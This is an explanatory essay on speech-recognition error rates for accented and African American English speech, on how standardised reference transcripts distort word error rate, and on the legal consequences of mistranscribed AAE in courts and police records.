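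L2-Arctic is the only dataset with spontaneous speech, but it had no standard speaker describing the picture story, so one of the researchers recorded a description. The Korean speakers' results are therefore compared with those of only one person. In OpenSLR83, all the Irish speakers were men, while half the Southern English speakers were women, so the gap between the two groups may partly reflect gender.

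Choosing the accent with the highest average error makes the gap as large as possible. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how badly a system can fail someone, but it is a poor guide to the gap for a typical minority accent. Because different teams built the systems for different purposes, the results don't isolate the effect of size or training data. The mixture is appropriate for Metzger and colleagues' aim, which was to describe the field as a whole.

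### Accuracy by accent in 2026

*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) fills some of these gaps. The researchers recorded unscripted, role-played customer-service calls in 14 accents, including AAE, and used them to test 12 openly available recognisers. They made the recordings for the study, so developers could not have trained on them. The transcribers kept non-standard grammar as spoken.

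| Accent | Average WER of 12 systems | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate overall |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Southern American | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Irish | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| Canadian | 9.9% | 6.9% |
| African American | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| British | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| South African | 11.9% | 8.9% |
| Welsh | 12.1% | 9.5% |
| Mexican | 12.2% | 9.3% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
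| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Chinese | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% |

All 12 systems made more errors on AAE than on General American. The average gap was 3 percentage points, compared with 16 in 2020, and the AAE error rate was about 1.4 times the General American rate, compared with 1.8 times. This is probably real progress, though the two tests used very different speech. People may use fewer dialect features in a customer-service call than in an interview about their lives. Also, nine of the ten AAE speakers in the newer test were women, and in 2020 the recognisers did much better with Black women than with Black men.

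The Canadian result is a reason for caution about small differences. Canadian English is close to General American, yet its error rate was almost as high as that of AAE. With only 10 to 16 speakers per accent, a gap of 3 points could come from dialect, a few individual speakers or their microphones. Error rates also don't closely match the prestige of the accents, since every system did better on Australian speakers than on General American ones, and the average error rate was higher for British speakers than for AAE speakers.

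Commercial services have large differences between accents too. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaSpeechBench*, collected spontaneous speech in six accents from YouTube and tested 15 systems. These are some of their error rates:

| System | Indian | Filipino | Singaporean | Chinese | Japanese | Scottish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chirp 3 | 8.1% | 12.0% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 18.7% | 31.3% |
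| Microsoft Azure | 33.0% | 13.0% | 14.3% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 28.2% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 11.8% | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.7% | 25.6% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 8.3% | 15.8% | 16.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 34.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 17.3% | 17.6% | 27.2% |

Scottish speakers had the highest error rate in 12 of the 15 systems, although they are the most likely of the six groups to speak English as a first language. Tu and colleagues included no standard accent, so they did not measure the kind of gap that Metzger and colleagues did. The videos also differ in topic and sound quality, which may account for some of the differences between accents.

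### Evidence of improvement

The best evidence that larger models help comes from comparing systems in the same family, because their developers and training methods are more alike. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports error rates for several such families on Fair-Speech.

| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 points |
| Whisper medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 points |
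| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points |
| Granite Speech 2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 3.4 points |
| Granite Speech 8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points |

Larger models made fewer errors on Black speakers in all three families. The gap between Black and white speakers almost closed in Whisper and narrowed in Qwen3-ASR, but it widened in Granite, where white speakers benefited more. Whisper large-v3 was the only one of the nine systems tested without a statistically significant gap.

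The same version of Whisper also did worse than smaller ones on recordings of Indian speakers from a different collection. The error rate fell from 17.6 per cent with the small model to 13.2 with the medium one, then rose to 19.0 with large-v3. About half of large-v3's errors were inserted words, sometimes repeated in loops. When one speaker read a sentence about an officer named Boyd, the model returned "the 1st day of the 1st day of" over and over. Yet in the YouTube test, large-v3 had an error rate of only 7.9 per cent on Indian speakers, so the problem may depend heavily on the recordings.

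Some developers now pay more attention to accents than the count of 12 in 61 suggests. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) includes a test of conversational English in 16 accents. The 1.7B model had an error rate of 16.1 per cent, compared with 21.3 for Whisper large-v3 and 28.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe. However, the test is Alibaba's own, and the published figure is an average over all 16 accents, so readers can't tell for which accents recognition improved.

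Developers can also train a recogniser on the accents it handles badly. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) did this with recorded conversations in 26 accents. Before the extra training, the large version of Whisper had an average word error rate of 58.3 per cent, with each accent counting equally. The gap between the best-served and worst-served accents was 114 percentage points, which is possible because word error rates can exceed 100 per cent. Ordinary training on the conversations cut the average to 26.7 per cent and the gap to 30.1 points.

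Swain and colleagues then added training objectives to make the results more equal, including one that concentrates on whichever accent currently has the highest error. The average error fell a little further, to 24.1 per cent, but the spread stayed about the same, at 30.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from training the system on speech in those accents. The test conversations came from the same collection as the training ones, so the improvement might be smaller on other recordings.

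## Who decides what the correct transcript is

Whoever types the reference transcript decides what the word error rate (WER) counts as an error. Suppose Ben says "they walking too fast", which is grammatical in African American English (AAE) without *are*. One typist writes exactly that, and another adds *are*. The table shows how two possible recognizer outputs would score against each version.

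| Reference transcript | Recogniser writes "they're walking too fast" | Recogniser writes "they walking too fast" |
|---|---|---|
| they walking too fast | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0 |
| they're walking too fast | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The recogniser that added a verb gets a perfect score against the standardised reference, and nobody looking at that score would suspect that it had changed anything. The recogniser that wrote what Ben said appears to have got a quarter of his words wrong, so an engineer choosing between the two systems would pick the one that changes what he said.

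Engineers usually tidy both texts before comparing them, but this doesn't solve the problem. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) tried the clean-up rules that OpenAI publishes with Whisper, which expand contractions, so "they're" becomes "they are". The output with the added verb still has an error rate of 0.25 against the first reference, and the faithful output still has an error rate of 0.20 against the second, because it now lacks one word out of five.

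### Rules for writing speech down

A transcription convention is a set of rules for what a transcript keeps, drops or rewrites. Even linguists who want to preserve a dialect need one. According to the user guide to CORAAL (2018), its interview transcribers write grammar as they hear it, as in "friends with they kids", but generally use standard spelling regardless of pronunciation. They make exceptions for some common forms, such as *finna* for "fixing to" and *aks* for "ask", but always write "used to" in full.

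Sometimes a transcriber can't tell grammar from pronunciation. A speaker who seems to say "the boy name Bill" may have dropped a final *d*, or may have used a verb without a past-tense ending. The rule is to write the standard form, "named". The guide describes the transcript as a proxy that helps people search the recording, not as an exact record of the speech. Researchers nevertheless treat it as exact whenever they calculate a WER from it, which is why Mojarad and Tang had to count *tes* as an error.

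Commercial transcribers may have less guidance. The transcription company Rev asks for "English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken" in its style guide, which Heuser and colleagues quote. A transcriber who hears "they walking" could reasonably add "are" if they learned at school that the phrase is bad grammar, or leave it as spoken if they know AAE.

Spelling dialect as it sounds also has an ugly history. Funderburk (2022), in *Oral History Transcription Style Guide*, describes the Federal Writers' Project, a US government programme that collected life stories in the 1930s. In Southern interviews, its mostly white staff used dialect spellings for 85 per cent of Black narrators but only 45 per cent of white ones. The novelist Toni Morrison objected that such spellings made Black speech look alien and deliberately unintelligible. Partly in reaction, oral historians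 at the University of North Carolina and Columbia University recommended standard English in the 1970s. A standardised transcript can therefore come from contempt for a dialect or from a wish to protect its speakers from contempt, and the wording may be the same in both cases.

### Six transcripts of the same ten hours

To find out how much such choices matter, Heuser and colleagues took 27 CORAAL recordings, about ten hours of AAE, and compared the linguists' original transcript with three they bought, two from Rev and one from Amberscript. For one of the Rev transcripts, they selected an option for African American accents, hoping to get transcribers who knew the dialect. They added two machine transcripts, one from Rev's recogniser and one from Whisper. They then scored the transcripts in pairs, treating one of each pair as the reference.

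The human transcripts differed from one another by a WER of about 10 to 20 per cent, although all the transcribers were professionals or trained researchers. The two Rev versions were the most alike, and the linguists' version differed most from Amberscript's. A recogniser's score could change by about 5 percentage points depending on which human transcript was the reference.

Heuser and colleagues tested for differences in hesitations (including false starts and repetitions), in grammar, and in short forms such as "gonna". They used 17 tests for grammar alone. Hesitations accounted for the most differences, followed by grammar, and short forms accounted for very few. The researchers considered the grammatical changes the most likely to misrepresent a speaker.

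McNamara and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same people, report that all three kinds together covered just under 30 per cent of the differences. If two transcripts differ by 10 to 20 per cent, the three kinds account for only about 3 to 6 percentage points of that. The rest must include mishearings, typing mistakes and matters of style that nobody tested for.

The speech recognisers seemed to reproduce the transcription habits in their training data. Rev's recogniser was trained on the work of Rev's transcribers, and Rev's human and machine transcripts were the most similar to one another. Whisper left out more words than Rev's recogniser, and more of its differences from the other transcripts involved hesitations, as one would expect if it had been trained on edited text.

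The evidence on grammar is less clear. Heuser and colleagues suspect that Rev's transcribers and its recogniser both tend to standardise AAE. But grammar made up about as large a share of the differences among the Rev versions as of those between the Rev versions and the linguists' version, which the researchers found confusing. One possible reason is that when two transcripts match on hesitations, they have fewer differences overall, so grammar can make up a large share of the total even if the number of grammatical differences is small.

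*Beyond Single Ground Truth* (Choi, Teleki et al., 2026) cites this study as showing that transcription style, not acoustic modelling, drives substantial measured disparities for AAE speakers, and that transcribers' conventions account for more variation than differences between recognisers do. The study doesn't show either. It included no white speakers, so it could not measure a racial disparity, and it never separated the effect of conventions from that of the systems. It concludes only that a single reference transcript may not be enough to settle how well a recogniser performs.

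### The case against a single reference

Choi and colleagues mainly argue that a recording has no single correct transcript, because people make transcripts for different purposes. A speech therapist may need every repetition, a lawyer may need to know that a witness said "I think", and a general reader may want neither. Developers who choose one convention and call the result "ground truth" hide that choice, which disadvantages people whose speech the convention handles badly. Choi and colleagues call this practice reference monism and consider it an epistemic injustice. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) similarly argues that when speakers of standard varieties write the reference transcripts, the error rate can become a means of enforcing conformity.

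Choi and colleagues are mostly concerned with hermeneutical injustice, which arises from gaps in shared concepts. Dialect fits Fricker's version awkwardly, but it fits hermeneutical ghettoisation, an idea they take from the philosopher Trystan Goetze. In hermeneutical ghettoisation, a group understands its own experience but can't convey it to outsiders who lack the means to interpret it, such as a typist who takes "they walking" for a mistake.

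They call the distance between what a speaker contributes and what a convention can represent the hermeneutical gap. To measure it, they compare two human transcripts of the same speech, one following the enforced convention *p*\* and the other following the convention *p*<sub>g</sub> that best suits the speaker's group *g*:

gap(*g*, *p*\*) = average of WER(transcript under *p*\*, transcript under *p*<sub>g</sub>)

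If the enforced convention changes "they walking too fast" to "they're walking too fast", one word in four differs, so the gap for that sentence is 0.25 before any recogniser processes it.

A second measure, Epistemic Injustice Distance (EID), concerns a particular recogniser. For each utterance, it subtracts the lowest WER that the output would get under any legitimate convention from the WER it gets under the enforced one:

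EID(*g*) = average of [WER under *p*\* − lowest WER under any legitimate convention]

ΔEID = EID(*g*) − EID(*g*′)

ΔEID compares two groups. If it is positive, enforcing one convention costs group *g* more than group *g*′.

Suppose the standardised convention is enforced, the verbatim convention is also legitimate, and a recogniser writes exactly what people say. For Ben's sentence, EID is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. If Anna says "they're walking too fast", both conventions produce the same text, so her EID is 0. ΔEID is therefore 0.25.

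Now suppose the recogniser writes "they're" for Ben. Its WER under the enforced convention is 0, the lowest possible, so EID is also 0. EID detects the penalty when a faithful output is scored against a standardised reference, but it misses cases where the recogniser and the typist make the same change. This is a serious limitation for dialect, because recognisers are trained on typists' transcripts.

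### What the experiment measured

Choi and colleagues tested their measures on people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. It can cause long pauses, repetitions and false starts, which clinicians use for diagnosis. They used just under nine hours of interviews with 30 people who had aphasia and 29 who did not, taken from a research collection called AphasiaBank. Rev's transcribers produced three versions of each interview. The verbatim version kept everything, the non-verbatim version removed hesitations and tidied the grammar, and the legal version kept hedges such as "I think" but could leave out slips.

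The researchers ran seven recogniser configurations, five of them Rev's. The table shows the error rates for one of these, the second version of Rev's recogniser in verbatim mode. The last column assumes the non-verbatim convention is enforced, which Choi and colleagues consider the usual practice in benchmarks.

| Speakers | Verbatim | Non-verbatim | Legal | EID, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
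| Without aphasia | 4.03% | 8.76% | 5.71% | 4.73 |
| Fluent aphasia | 14.95% | 26.06% | 13.92% | 12.14 |
| Non-fluent aphasia | 17.53% | 30.44% | 19.60% | 12.91 |
| Everyone | 9.81% | 17.38% | 10.46% | not given |

For people with non-fluent aphasia, EID is 30.44 − 17.53 = 12.91 points. For people without aphasia, it is 8.76 − 4.03 = 4.73 points, so ΔEID is 8.18 points. These figures use the best convention for each group as a whole. The formal definition uses the best convention for each utterance, which would normally give a somewhat higher EID.

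The transcription convention explains some of the disparity, but less than half. The recogniser did worse on aphasic speech whichever transcript the researchers used. The gap between the two groups was 21.68 points under the non-verbatim convention and 13.50 points under the verbatim convention, which suited both groups best.

The disadvantaged group does not always fare worse. With the third version of Rev's recogniser in its legal mode, EID was 1.37 points higher for people without aphasia than for people with non-fluent aphasia. In non-verbatim mode it was zero for everyone, because the recogniser and the reference left out the same things. A transcript with an EID of zero may still be little use to a clinician who needs to count hesitations.

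Choi and colleagues recommend that developers replace the single error rate with a WER-Range, which runs from the lowest to the highest WER across legitimate conventions. For the recogniser in the table, the range is 9.81 to 17.38 per cent. The range was 12.91 points wide for people with non-fluent aphasia and 4.73 points for people without aphasia.

In the same results, changing the convention moved each configuration's overall WER by 4.5 to 7.6 points, while changing the configuration under a fixed convention moved it by 15.7 to 21.6 points. Some of that second difference is also due to style, since the configurations include verbatim and non-verbatim modes, but the results still don't suggest that conventions generally affect WER more than systems do.

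### From aphasia to dialect

None of this work measured dialect. Choi and colleagues say their framework should apply wherever several legitimate conventions exist, including across dialects, but that they have not validated EID for dialect speakers.

In one respect their argument is stronger for dialect than for aphasia. A typist who deletes three "um"s can plausibly claim to have kept what the speaker meant to say, but adding *are* replaces one correct sentence with another, and turning "I be in my office" into "I'll be in my office" changes what the speaker claimed.

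But standardising grammar probably has a smaller effect on AAE speakers' average scores. In the speech that Koenecke and colleagues tested in 2020, standardising all the AAE grammar would have changed only about 1 per cent of the words, assuming one word per feature. Verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts in the aphasia experiment differed by about 7 to 11 per cent. The effect would be much larger for people who use a lot of AAE grammar.

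The closest thing to a measurement on dialect comes from Switzerland, where people speak Swiss German but mostly write Standard German. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports a WER of 25.6 per cent against Standard German references. It also reports that 64.4 per cent of the transcripts conveyed the right meaning, including many whose wording had been counted as wrong. An adjusted score that allowed for such differences was 13.8 per cent. So a mismatch of conventions can account for a large part of a dialect's error rate. The Swiss task is openly one of translation, though, and readers expect Standard German, whereas a transcript of AAE in standard grammar isn't usually labelled as a translation.

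### Whether extra references excuse mistakes

If a recogniser only has to match one of several transcripts, it has more chances to be right by luck. McNamara and colleagues, for example, had a verbatim and an edited transcript of 16 hours of podcasts, and accepted either wherever the two differed. OpenAI's commercial service had a WER of 11.21 per cent against the verbatim transcript and 9.62 per cent against the edited one, but only 5.45 per cent when it could match either.

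They take this as evidence that ordinary tests overstate how many serious errors recognisers make. Accepting more than one transcript can also change which system looks best. On recordings of companies' earnings calls, Rev's recogniser had the lowest WER against each transcript separately, as long as its mode matched the transcript's style. When either transcript was accepted, OpenAI's service had the lowest WER.

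Under this method, adding a reference can never raise the score, however bad the reference is. McNamara and colleagues concede that the method can mask transcribers' mistakes. Mixing two transcripts word by word would have made "i'm guessing this is i'm imagine you had to guess" a correct answer, so they only allowed switching between transcripts for whole stretches of text. References can also be wrong. *What Is in a WER?* (2026), a study of recognition for Sudanese Arabic, found a copy of a speech corpus in which only 85 of 3,547 recordings had the right transcript. Most of the others had the text of a neighbouring clip.

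If the reference is standardised, a test on dialect speech may miss exactly the change it ought to catch. When "they're walking too fast" is one of the acceptable answers, a recogniser loses no marks for adding the verb. As a partial remedy for bias towards one style, McNamara and colleagues propose scoring only the stretches where both transcripts agree. That doesn't help Ben, because the transcripts disagree about his first word. The word drops out of the test, and both recognisers get full marks for "walking too fast".

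Choi and colleagues respond to the worry about leniency by restricting which conventions count. A legitimate convention must be professionally recognised, for instance in a published manual, must serve an identifiable purpose, and must not be designed to make a particular system look good or bad. These conditions rule out nonsense, but a convention of writing AAE in standard grammar could meet all three. Choi and colleagues accept that a recognised convention may have no real authority over communities that had no say in it, and they want to add conventions made by or with those communities. However, adding the verbatim transcript doesn't remove the standardised one, so the lowest score stays at zero.

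The full range is more useful than the minimum. For the recogniser that wrote "they're", it runs from 0 to 0.25, so a reader can see that the score depends on the convention. Listing each score with its convention, as Choi and colleagues also suggest, is better still, because it shows that the 0.25 comes from comparing the output with what Ben said. They reject averaging because it would hide how much the score varies between conventions. For example, a system whose WER runs from 10 to 14 per cent has the same midpoint as one whose WER runs from 5 to 19.

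### Readers who want edited text

Many people don't want a verbatim transcript. Someone following a lecture through captions may be unable to read as fast as the lecturer talks, and every "um" and false start gives them more to read. Choi and colleagues answer that they are concerned with how developers test recognisers, not with what recognisers should show users. A captioning service can give its readers clean text even if its developers tested the system against verbatim transcripts.

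The need for readable captions gives little reason to standardise dialect, though a developer who sells captions will still care most about the score against clean text. Removing hesitations shortens the text, but changing "they walking" to "they're walking" does not. Some readers would no doubt find standard grammar easier, but they would be reading a translation, and with habitual *be* it could be a wrong one. Heuser and colleagues suggest letting customers choose whether a transcript keeps a dialect's grammar or replaces it with standard constructions, which would at least make the change visible.

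Cost is a more practical objection, since every extra convention means paying someone to produce another transcript. Choi and colleagues point out that developers would pay for the transcripts once per benchmark and could then reuse them. They could also start with 10 to 20 per cent of the recordings and continue only if the range was wide. At the very least, developers could name the convention beside the score at no cost.

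Choi and colleagues also suggest using simple rules to generate edited versions from one careful verbatim transcript. The reverse isn't possible, because a program can turn "they walking" into "they're walking" but can't recover from "they're walking" which of the two the speaker said. Editing by rule is also cruder than editing by hand. When McNamara and colleagues cleaned up their verbatim podcast transcripts automatically, many of the differences in style remained.

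### Standard speech as the answer key

Writing the reference transcript in standard English is the most literal way in which speech technology favours the standard dialect. When a typist writes "they're walking too fast" as the reference for Ben's sentence, the standard wording becomes the correct answer by definition, and Ben's own words become an error. By contrast, a recogniser that favours standard wording has only learned that it is common, and a developer who tests on standard speakers has merely left other speakers out. An ambiguous style guide and a typist's schooling are enough to produce such a transcript, even if nobody has decided that AAE is wrong.

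Choi and colleagues describe this as a credibility excess for standard speakers, whose speech patterns are "assumed correct by default", and a deficit for speakers of marginalised dialects. They attribute the idea to Davis, but an excess that favours standard speakers is credibility excess in Medina's sense.

Even Medina's sense fits only loosely, because the undue trust goes to a wording, as it does inside the recogniser. A typist who "corrects" Ben may believe everything he says about the people walking too fast, but still overrides his authority over his own words. If the typist does this because AAE sounds careless to them, the prejudice works much as Fricker describes, except that it distorts the record of Ben's testimony rather than how far anyone believes it.

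Choi and colleagues also write as if a high error rate penalised the speaker. The rate measures the recogniser's performance, and a high rate for one group could prompt a developer to improve the system. But engineers train and select systems to lower their error rates, and when the reference transcripts are standardised, the way to lower the rate on AAE is to standardise more of it. The harm to speakers comes later, when courts and others who need to know what somebody actually said use the resulting system.

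Speakers could have a say in the reference transcript. Funderburk describes the practice at the Margaret Walker Center, an archive at Jackson State University, where staff send narrators a draft transcript and the recording and allow four weeks for corrections. Staff put fidelity to the narrator first, and the narrator can make the final decision. Benchmark developers could do the same with new recordings, but they would have to ask speakers only whether the transcript matches what they said. Ben might well prefer "they're" in a transcript that strangers will read, and an archive should respect that, but a test of whether a recogniser heard him correctly still needs the sentence he said.

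## Court transcripts of African American English

### Rachel Jeantel's testimony

One juror at George Zimmerman's 2013 trial found Rachel Jeantel not credible. Jeantel, who was 19, had been on the phone to Trayvon Martin until shortly before Zimmerman killed him. The jury heard her speak, so a faulty record of her testimony can't explain the juror's judgment. King and Rickford describe how people in court struggled to understand her AAE. When she said "second later", without a plural *-s*, the court reporter asked her to clarify. A juror also interrupted to ask whether Martin had said the man was following him "again" or "still". The judge replied that jurors couldn't ask questions, but could raise a hand if they didn't understand.

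The jurors deliberated for more than sixteen hours without a written transcript, though they could ask the court to play back particular passages. People who commented on news stories were harsher than the juror. One called Jeantel "a dullard, an idiot". Another complained that they couldn't understand three-quarters of her testimony, and concluded that everyone should learn to speak correct English.

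This looks like a credibility deficit, but a single trial can't show how much her dialect contributed to it. King and Rickford list other possible reasons for the acquittal, including the choice to charge Zimmerman with second-degree murder instead of manslaughter. They also cite a 2019 study by Courtney Kurinec and Charles Weaver. Jurors in that study found AAE-speaking defendants and defence witnesses less credible and less educated than speakers of General American English, and returned more guilty verdicts.

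Jeantel also had to defend herself against an error in the transcript of her deposition. Lawyers may question a witness under oath in a deposition before trial and later use the transcript to cross-examine that witness. In *Testifying While Black*, a blog post about a study of the same name, Taylor Jones and Kalbfeld recall watching Jeantel defend herself against the claim that she had said something she hadn't. Jones, a linguist, later listened to the deposition tape and agreed with King and Rickford that the transcript was wrong. Jeantel was right about what she had said, but anyone who trusted the transcript would have thought she was changing her story. It is impossible to say how much this affected the jury.

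Transcripts matter even more on appeal, because appeal judges usually don't hear the witnesses. *More Than What Meets the Ear* (Alger, 2021) quotes a maxim of appellate law that "if it is not in the record, it did not happen". US federal law requires a verbatim record, but Alger writes that readers expect court reporters to clean up speech that seems ungrammatical. Lawyers and judges usually correct obvious slips, such as a sentence under the wrong speaker's name, but they are less likely to query a mistranscribed sentence that reads well.

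### What Philadelphia's court reporters wrote

The dispute over Jeantel's deposition prompted Jones and Kalbfeld to test how well court reporters transcribe AAE. They and two colleagues recruited 27 reporters from Philadelphia's courts, about a third of the official pool (Jones et al., 2019). Nine native speakers of AAE, from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City, recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The sentences covered 13 features of AAE grammar, alone and in combination.

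Each reporter heard a warning tone, then the same sentence twice, then ten seconds of silence. They had to transcribe the sentence and paraphrase it in "classroom English", though paraphrasing is not part of their job. They told the researchers that the sound was better than they were used to in court and that they had more than enough time.

On average, the Philadelphia court reporters transcribed 82.9 per cent of words and 59.5 per cent of whole sentences correctly. None of them reached the 95 per cent accuracy that their certification required. Word accuracy is the fairer measure to compare with that standard, because a reporter who got 95 per cent of words right, with the mistakes scattered at random, would get only about 70 per cent of seven-word sentences completely right (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). Even on this measure, the reporters got more than three times as many words wrong as the standard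 allows.

The transcription errors were concentrated in certain sentences. Overall, 17.1 per cent of words were wrong, and 40.5 per cent of sentences contained a mistake. If the sentences were all about the same length, roughly 42 per cent of the words in a faulty sentence were wrong on average (17.1 / 40.5). In 31 per cent of all sentences, or about three-quarters of the faulty ones, the errors changed the who, what, when or where.

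| What the speaker said | What a reporter wrote | The reporter's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| he don't be in that neighborhood | We going to be in this neighborhood | (the same, with *are* added) |
| He a delivery man | he's Larry, man | He's a leery man |
| He don't eat meat | He's bindling me | He's bindling me |

The speaker of the first sentence meant that a certain man isn't usually in that neighbourhood. In the reporter's version, the speaker doesn't mention the man and instead announces a plan to be there with other people. If a defendant had said the original sentence to show that the man couldn't have been involved, the transcript could make the defendant sound involved instead.

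The court reporters paraphrased only about a third of the sentences correctly. Sometimes they transcribed every word correctly but misunderstood the sentence, and in a few cases they understood a sentence but transcribed it wrongly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that 11 per cent of the transcriptions were classed as gibberish.

Many of the reporters assumed from the voices that the speakers were criminals, and many wished the speakers used "better" English. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones, and often pointed out that they "don't speak like that" themselves. Jones and Kalbfeld stress that the reporters were professionals who wanted to improve, and that their training didn't match the work. Certification mostly tests reporters on the speech of lawyers and judges.

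The remarks about criminals show the kind of prejudice that Fricker's account requires, but the experiment did not test whether prejudice caused the mistakes. An unprejudiced reporter who had never learned what a stressed *been* means could still mishear it. Prejudice seems more clearly involved when reporters who had written nonsense then blamed the speakers for it.

The results come from one city, and the test sentences had far more AAE grammar than most conversation. In court, a reporter would also have the rest of the testimony to help. But reporters in the test heard each sentence twice over good loudspeakers, which wouldn't normally happen in court. The rules encourage reporters to ask when they don't understand, as the one at the Zimmerman trial did, but Jones and Kalbfeld say courts strongly discourage it in practice.

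### Right words, wrong meaning

A transcript can have every word right and still mislead a reader who doesn't know the dialect. Jones and Kalbfeld describe an appeal over whether a court could admit the statement "he finna shoot me", in which *finna* means "about to". A judge wrote that nobody could determine the tense, because the speaker might have meant "he was finna shoot me". But speakers of African American English leave out *is* but not *was*, so the sentence can only be about the present.

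In *Black English for Lawyers*, the legal scholar Walker (2025) gives invented examples of AAE. Marcus, on trial for an attempted crime, says "I was tryna break in, but I decided against it". In AAE, *tryna* can mean only that he wanted or intended to, which would not be an attempt. LaTanya says that "the tall man knew John shot him". A speaker of standard English would take John to be the killer, but she probably means that the tall man, who knew John, fired the shot.

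Punctuation also affects how a transcript is understood. When police in Louisiana questioned Warren Demesme, he asked them to "just give me a lawyer dog". They did not provide one, and he later confessed. According to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Student Fellow Project*, the only state Supreme Court justice to give an opinion called the reference to a "lawyer dog" too ambiguous to count as a request for counsel. A comma before "dog" would have made it obvious that Demesme was addressing the officer. The usual word error rate would not include this mistake, because engineers generally remove punctuation before scoring.

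The judge could deny Demesme what he had asked for without thinking him a liar. That makes the case closer to hermeneutical injustice than to a credibility deficit, although Demesme and the people he usually spoke to would have easily understood the request. But a reader who had already decided that Demesme was evasive would find it easier to believe that his request was unclear.

### Private transcription by people and machines

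Lawyers also send recordings to private transcription companies, for example when no stenographer was present. Walker had planned to test these companies by having native speakers read the same material in different dialects. This would ensure that differences in accuracy weren't due to one group talking about harder subjects, and would allow a direct comparison with the companies' work on standard English. The Philadelphia figures instead compare court reporters' accuracy with a certification standard.

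Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, reports an experiment in which both human and AI transcriptions contained more mistakes on Black English than on Standard American English. The mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that would matter legally. Grieshofer and Haworth (2026), in the *Introduction* to the book in which the study appears, note that the Black English speakers were men and trace the errors to unfamiliar sounds, grammar, vocabulary and names.

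Some of the transcripts placed nonexistent people at the scene. In the Philadelphia experiment, one reporter made this kind of error by mistaking a stressed *been* for a man called Ben. In a criminal case, investigators might look for this extra person, or a lawyer might ask the witness why nobody else had mentioned him. The witness would then seem to have made him up, although the error was the transcriber's.

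Walker recommends training both human transcribers and recognisers on non-standard dialects, consulting experts when Black English is used as evidence, and considering whether courts should admit such unreliable transcripts at all. People and machines both did worse on Black English, so a court could not expect to eliminate the disparity by replacing one with the other.

### Where courts and police use automatic transcripts

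Indiana's Supreme Court has been testing AI transcripts in Marion County for appeals by people a court has committed to mental health treatment. Chief Justice Loretta Rush told legislators that a record that used to take weeks or months now takes minutes, The Indiana Lawyer's *State of the Judiciary* reports. Indiana Court Times (2025) describes the early results of the two-year pilot as very promising. Three of the first seven cases included requests for Supreme Court review, and the court decided those requests within an average of three days of the final response.

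Speed is valuable to someone appealing against a commitment, but these results don't measure accuracy. Accuracy may be unusually important in such appeals because a garbled transcript can make a coherent person seem confused. A recogniser once transcribed a man's memory of second grade as "With seven braids, He'd give me a nickname Snake". A judge who read that might take it as evidence about the speaker's state of mind. There is no report of this happening in Indiana, but an AAE speaker would face a greater risk of it than a speaker of standard English.

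In one Ohio county, a court employee runs recordings of hearings through a speech recogniser to produce a draft in a Word document. The court still has to certify the final record, and Judge Andrew Ballard told Court News Ohio that "nothing is certified straight from AI." North Dakota's state court administrator proposed recording every proceeding from January 2026 and allowing recognisers to produce transcripts, according to Government Technology. Critics warned about errors and the loss of skilled stenographers. AI Spectrum India's *Ministry of Justice Explores AI Transcription to Boost Court Transparency* (2026) reports that the courts service in England and Wales was studying whether AI could cut the cost of transcribing hearings and remain accurate enough for legal use.

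Police forces are also interested in speech recognition. The House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) records the first session of an inquiry into police transcription, held in September 2025. In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, submitted to the inquiry, the linguist Harrington describes responses to a freedom of information request sent to all 43 territorial forces in England and Wales. Several forces were exploring speech recognition for body-worn video, emergency calls and other recordings. Some evidence storage systems already offer a transcript at the click of a button. Harrington warns against using that feature for evidence and says a recogniser's output should be treated only as a first draft.

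The main safeguard in these proposals is a human check, which may not work well. Harrington and colleagues gave people a recogniser's transcripts and asked them to correct the errors. In one case, a speaker said "But yeah, no" and the recogniser wrote "Yeah I know", turning a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40 per cent of participants corrected it. Someone who has read a transcript expects to hear its words and so tends to hear them, an effect psychologists call priming.

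Priming is likely to be worst when the incorrect transcription is fluent. Most people would notice something wrong with "He's bindling me", but "We going to be in this neighborhood" makes sense. A checker who doesn't know habitual *be* may miss the error even when listening carefully.

Richardson et al. (2023), in *Understanding the role of transcription in evidential consistency of police interview records*, write that courts in England and Wales routinely receive the transcript of a police interview instead of the recording. A prosecution lawyer and a police representative then often read it aloud like a script. Jurors who hear only this reading cannot notice if the speaker said something different.

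### Whether a trusted transcript has too much credibility

Trusting a transcript too much can lead to a separate mistake, trusting its speaker too little. If the transcript misreports what the speaker said, a judge who relies on it may come to distrust the speaker, even with no initial prejudice against them. This may have happened to Jeantel over her deposition.

A judge who trusts an unchecked machine transcript too much overestimates an instrument. Strictly, this gives no one a credibility excess, because a speech recogniser, like a thermometer, does not testify. This misplaced trust can still harm Ben as a knower, since the judge no longer believes him about his own words.

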